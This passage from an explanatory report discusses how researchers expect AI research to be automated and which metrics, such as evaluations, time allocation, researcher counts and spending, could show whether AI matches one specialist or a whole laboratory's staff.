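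Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was recognising which ideas were good. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

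One researcher at a frontier company proposed a threshold other than the performance of a person or a group. He called it a "bootstrapping level", the point at which a model can judge and rank its own answers. He argued that once models can do this reliably, research will no longer have to wait for people. If he is right, the decisive change would be to make AI research more like mathematics, where proof checkers already judge answers, and this could happen before AI matches a laboratory's staff in every speciality.

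Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants noted that company researchers see new models early, but also that people who expect automation are more likely to join those companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate. They also said academics can lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, so the numbers describe this group and not the whole profession.

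### Measurements that could tell the thresholds apart

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects, because no single one is reliable. Some could be used to compare AI with one person or with a community, though most were not meant for that.

Two hypothetical laboratories each have ten specialities with 100 people in each, and every project needs equal work from all ten. In the first laboratory, AI does 90 per cent of the work in every speciality and people do the rest. In the second, AI does all the work in nine specialities and none in the tenth. AI therefore does 90 per cent of the total work in both laboratories. It does its part instantly, and nobody can change speciality.

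In the first laboratory, AI does nine tenths of each specialist's job. The laboratory becomes ten times as fast because everyone can concentrate on the remaining tenth, but the AI can't fully replace any specialist. In the second, the AI can replace any of 900 specialists, but projects take as long as before because every project still needs the other 100. Neither AI has reached the group threshold. A test of the single-person threshold would rate the second laboratory's AI much higher, even though it hasn't sped up research.

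Here is how some of the proposed metrics would deal with the two laboratories:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and randomised comparisons of people with AI | Whether AI matches one specialist at a given job | Easy to miss work that joins the specialities together |
| Researchers' time allocation | Which work still needs people, and in which specialities | Companies have to collect detailed data |
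| Number of researchers | Whether AI can replace whole groups of staff | A company may keep hiring because AI makes the remaining work more valuable |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still set the direction | A company may hand over decisions before AI is good at them |
| Share of spending that goes to capital, including computing, instead of staff | How far money is moving from people to machines | Scarce specialists may become more expensive |
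| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they are | People misjudge their own speed |

Evaluations test the single-person threshold most directly. The best measure for the group threshold is how people spend their working time, provided that the laboratory records it by speciality. Those records would distinguish a laboratory where people in all ten specialities still do a small part of their old work from one where nine specialities have no work left for people and the tenth is as busy as ever. AI would reach the group threshold only when no speciality needed people, even to decide what to do and combine the results.

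Spending is harder to interpret. Willison (2026) noticed a sharp rise in AI spending per researcher at OpenAI in late July 2026, and guessed that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise suggests that researchers found the new model worth using much more. But a laboratory could also spend more because many of its attempts were failing, or less because the same work had become cheaper.

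Pretraining loss cannot show which threshold a system has met, since a better model has a lower loss whoever built it. Pachocki instead proposes it as a shared limit that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One of Field and colleagues' participants said of red lines in general that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. For example, a company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research.

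Outsiders could estimate some of these metrics now. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers and the uses of computing power, for which there are public sources. Data on time allocation has to come from inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties develop software to track it. They also propose that companies confidentially report to governments the figures they won't publish. Such reporting may become more important, because 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding or research for their own use.
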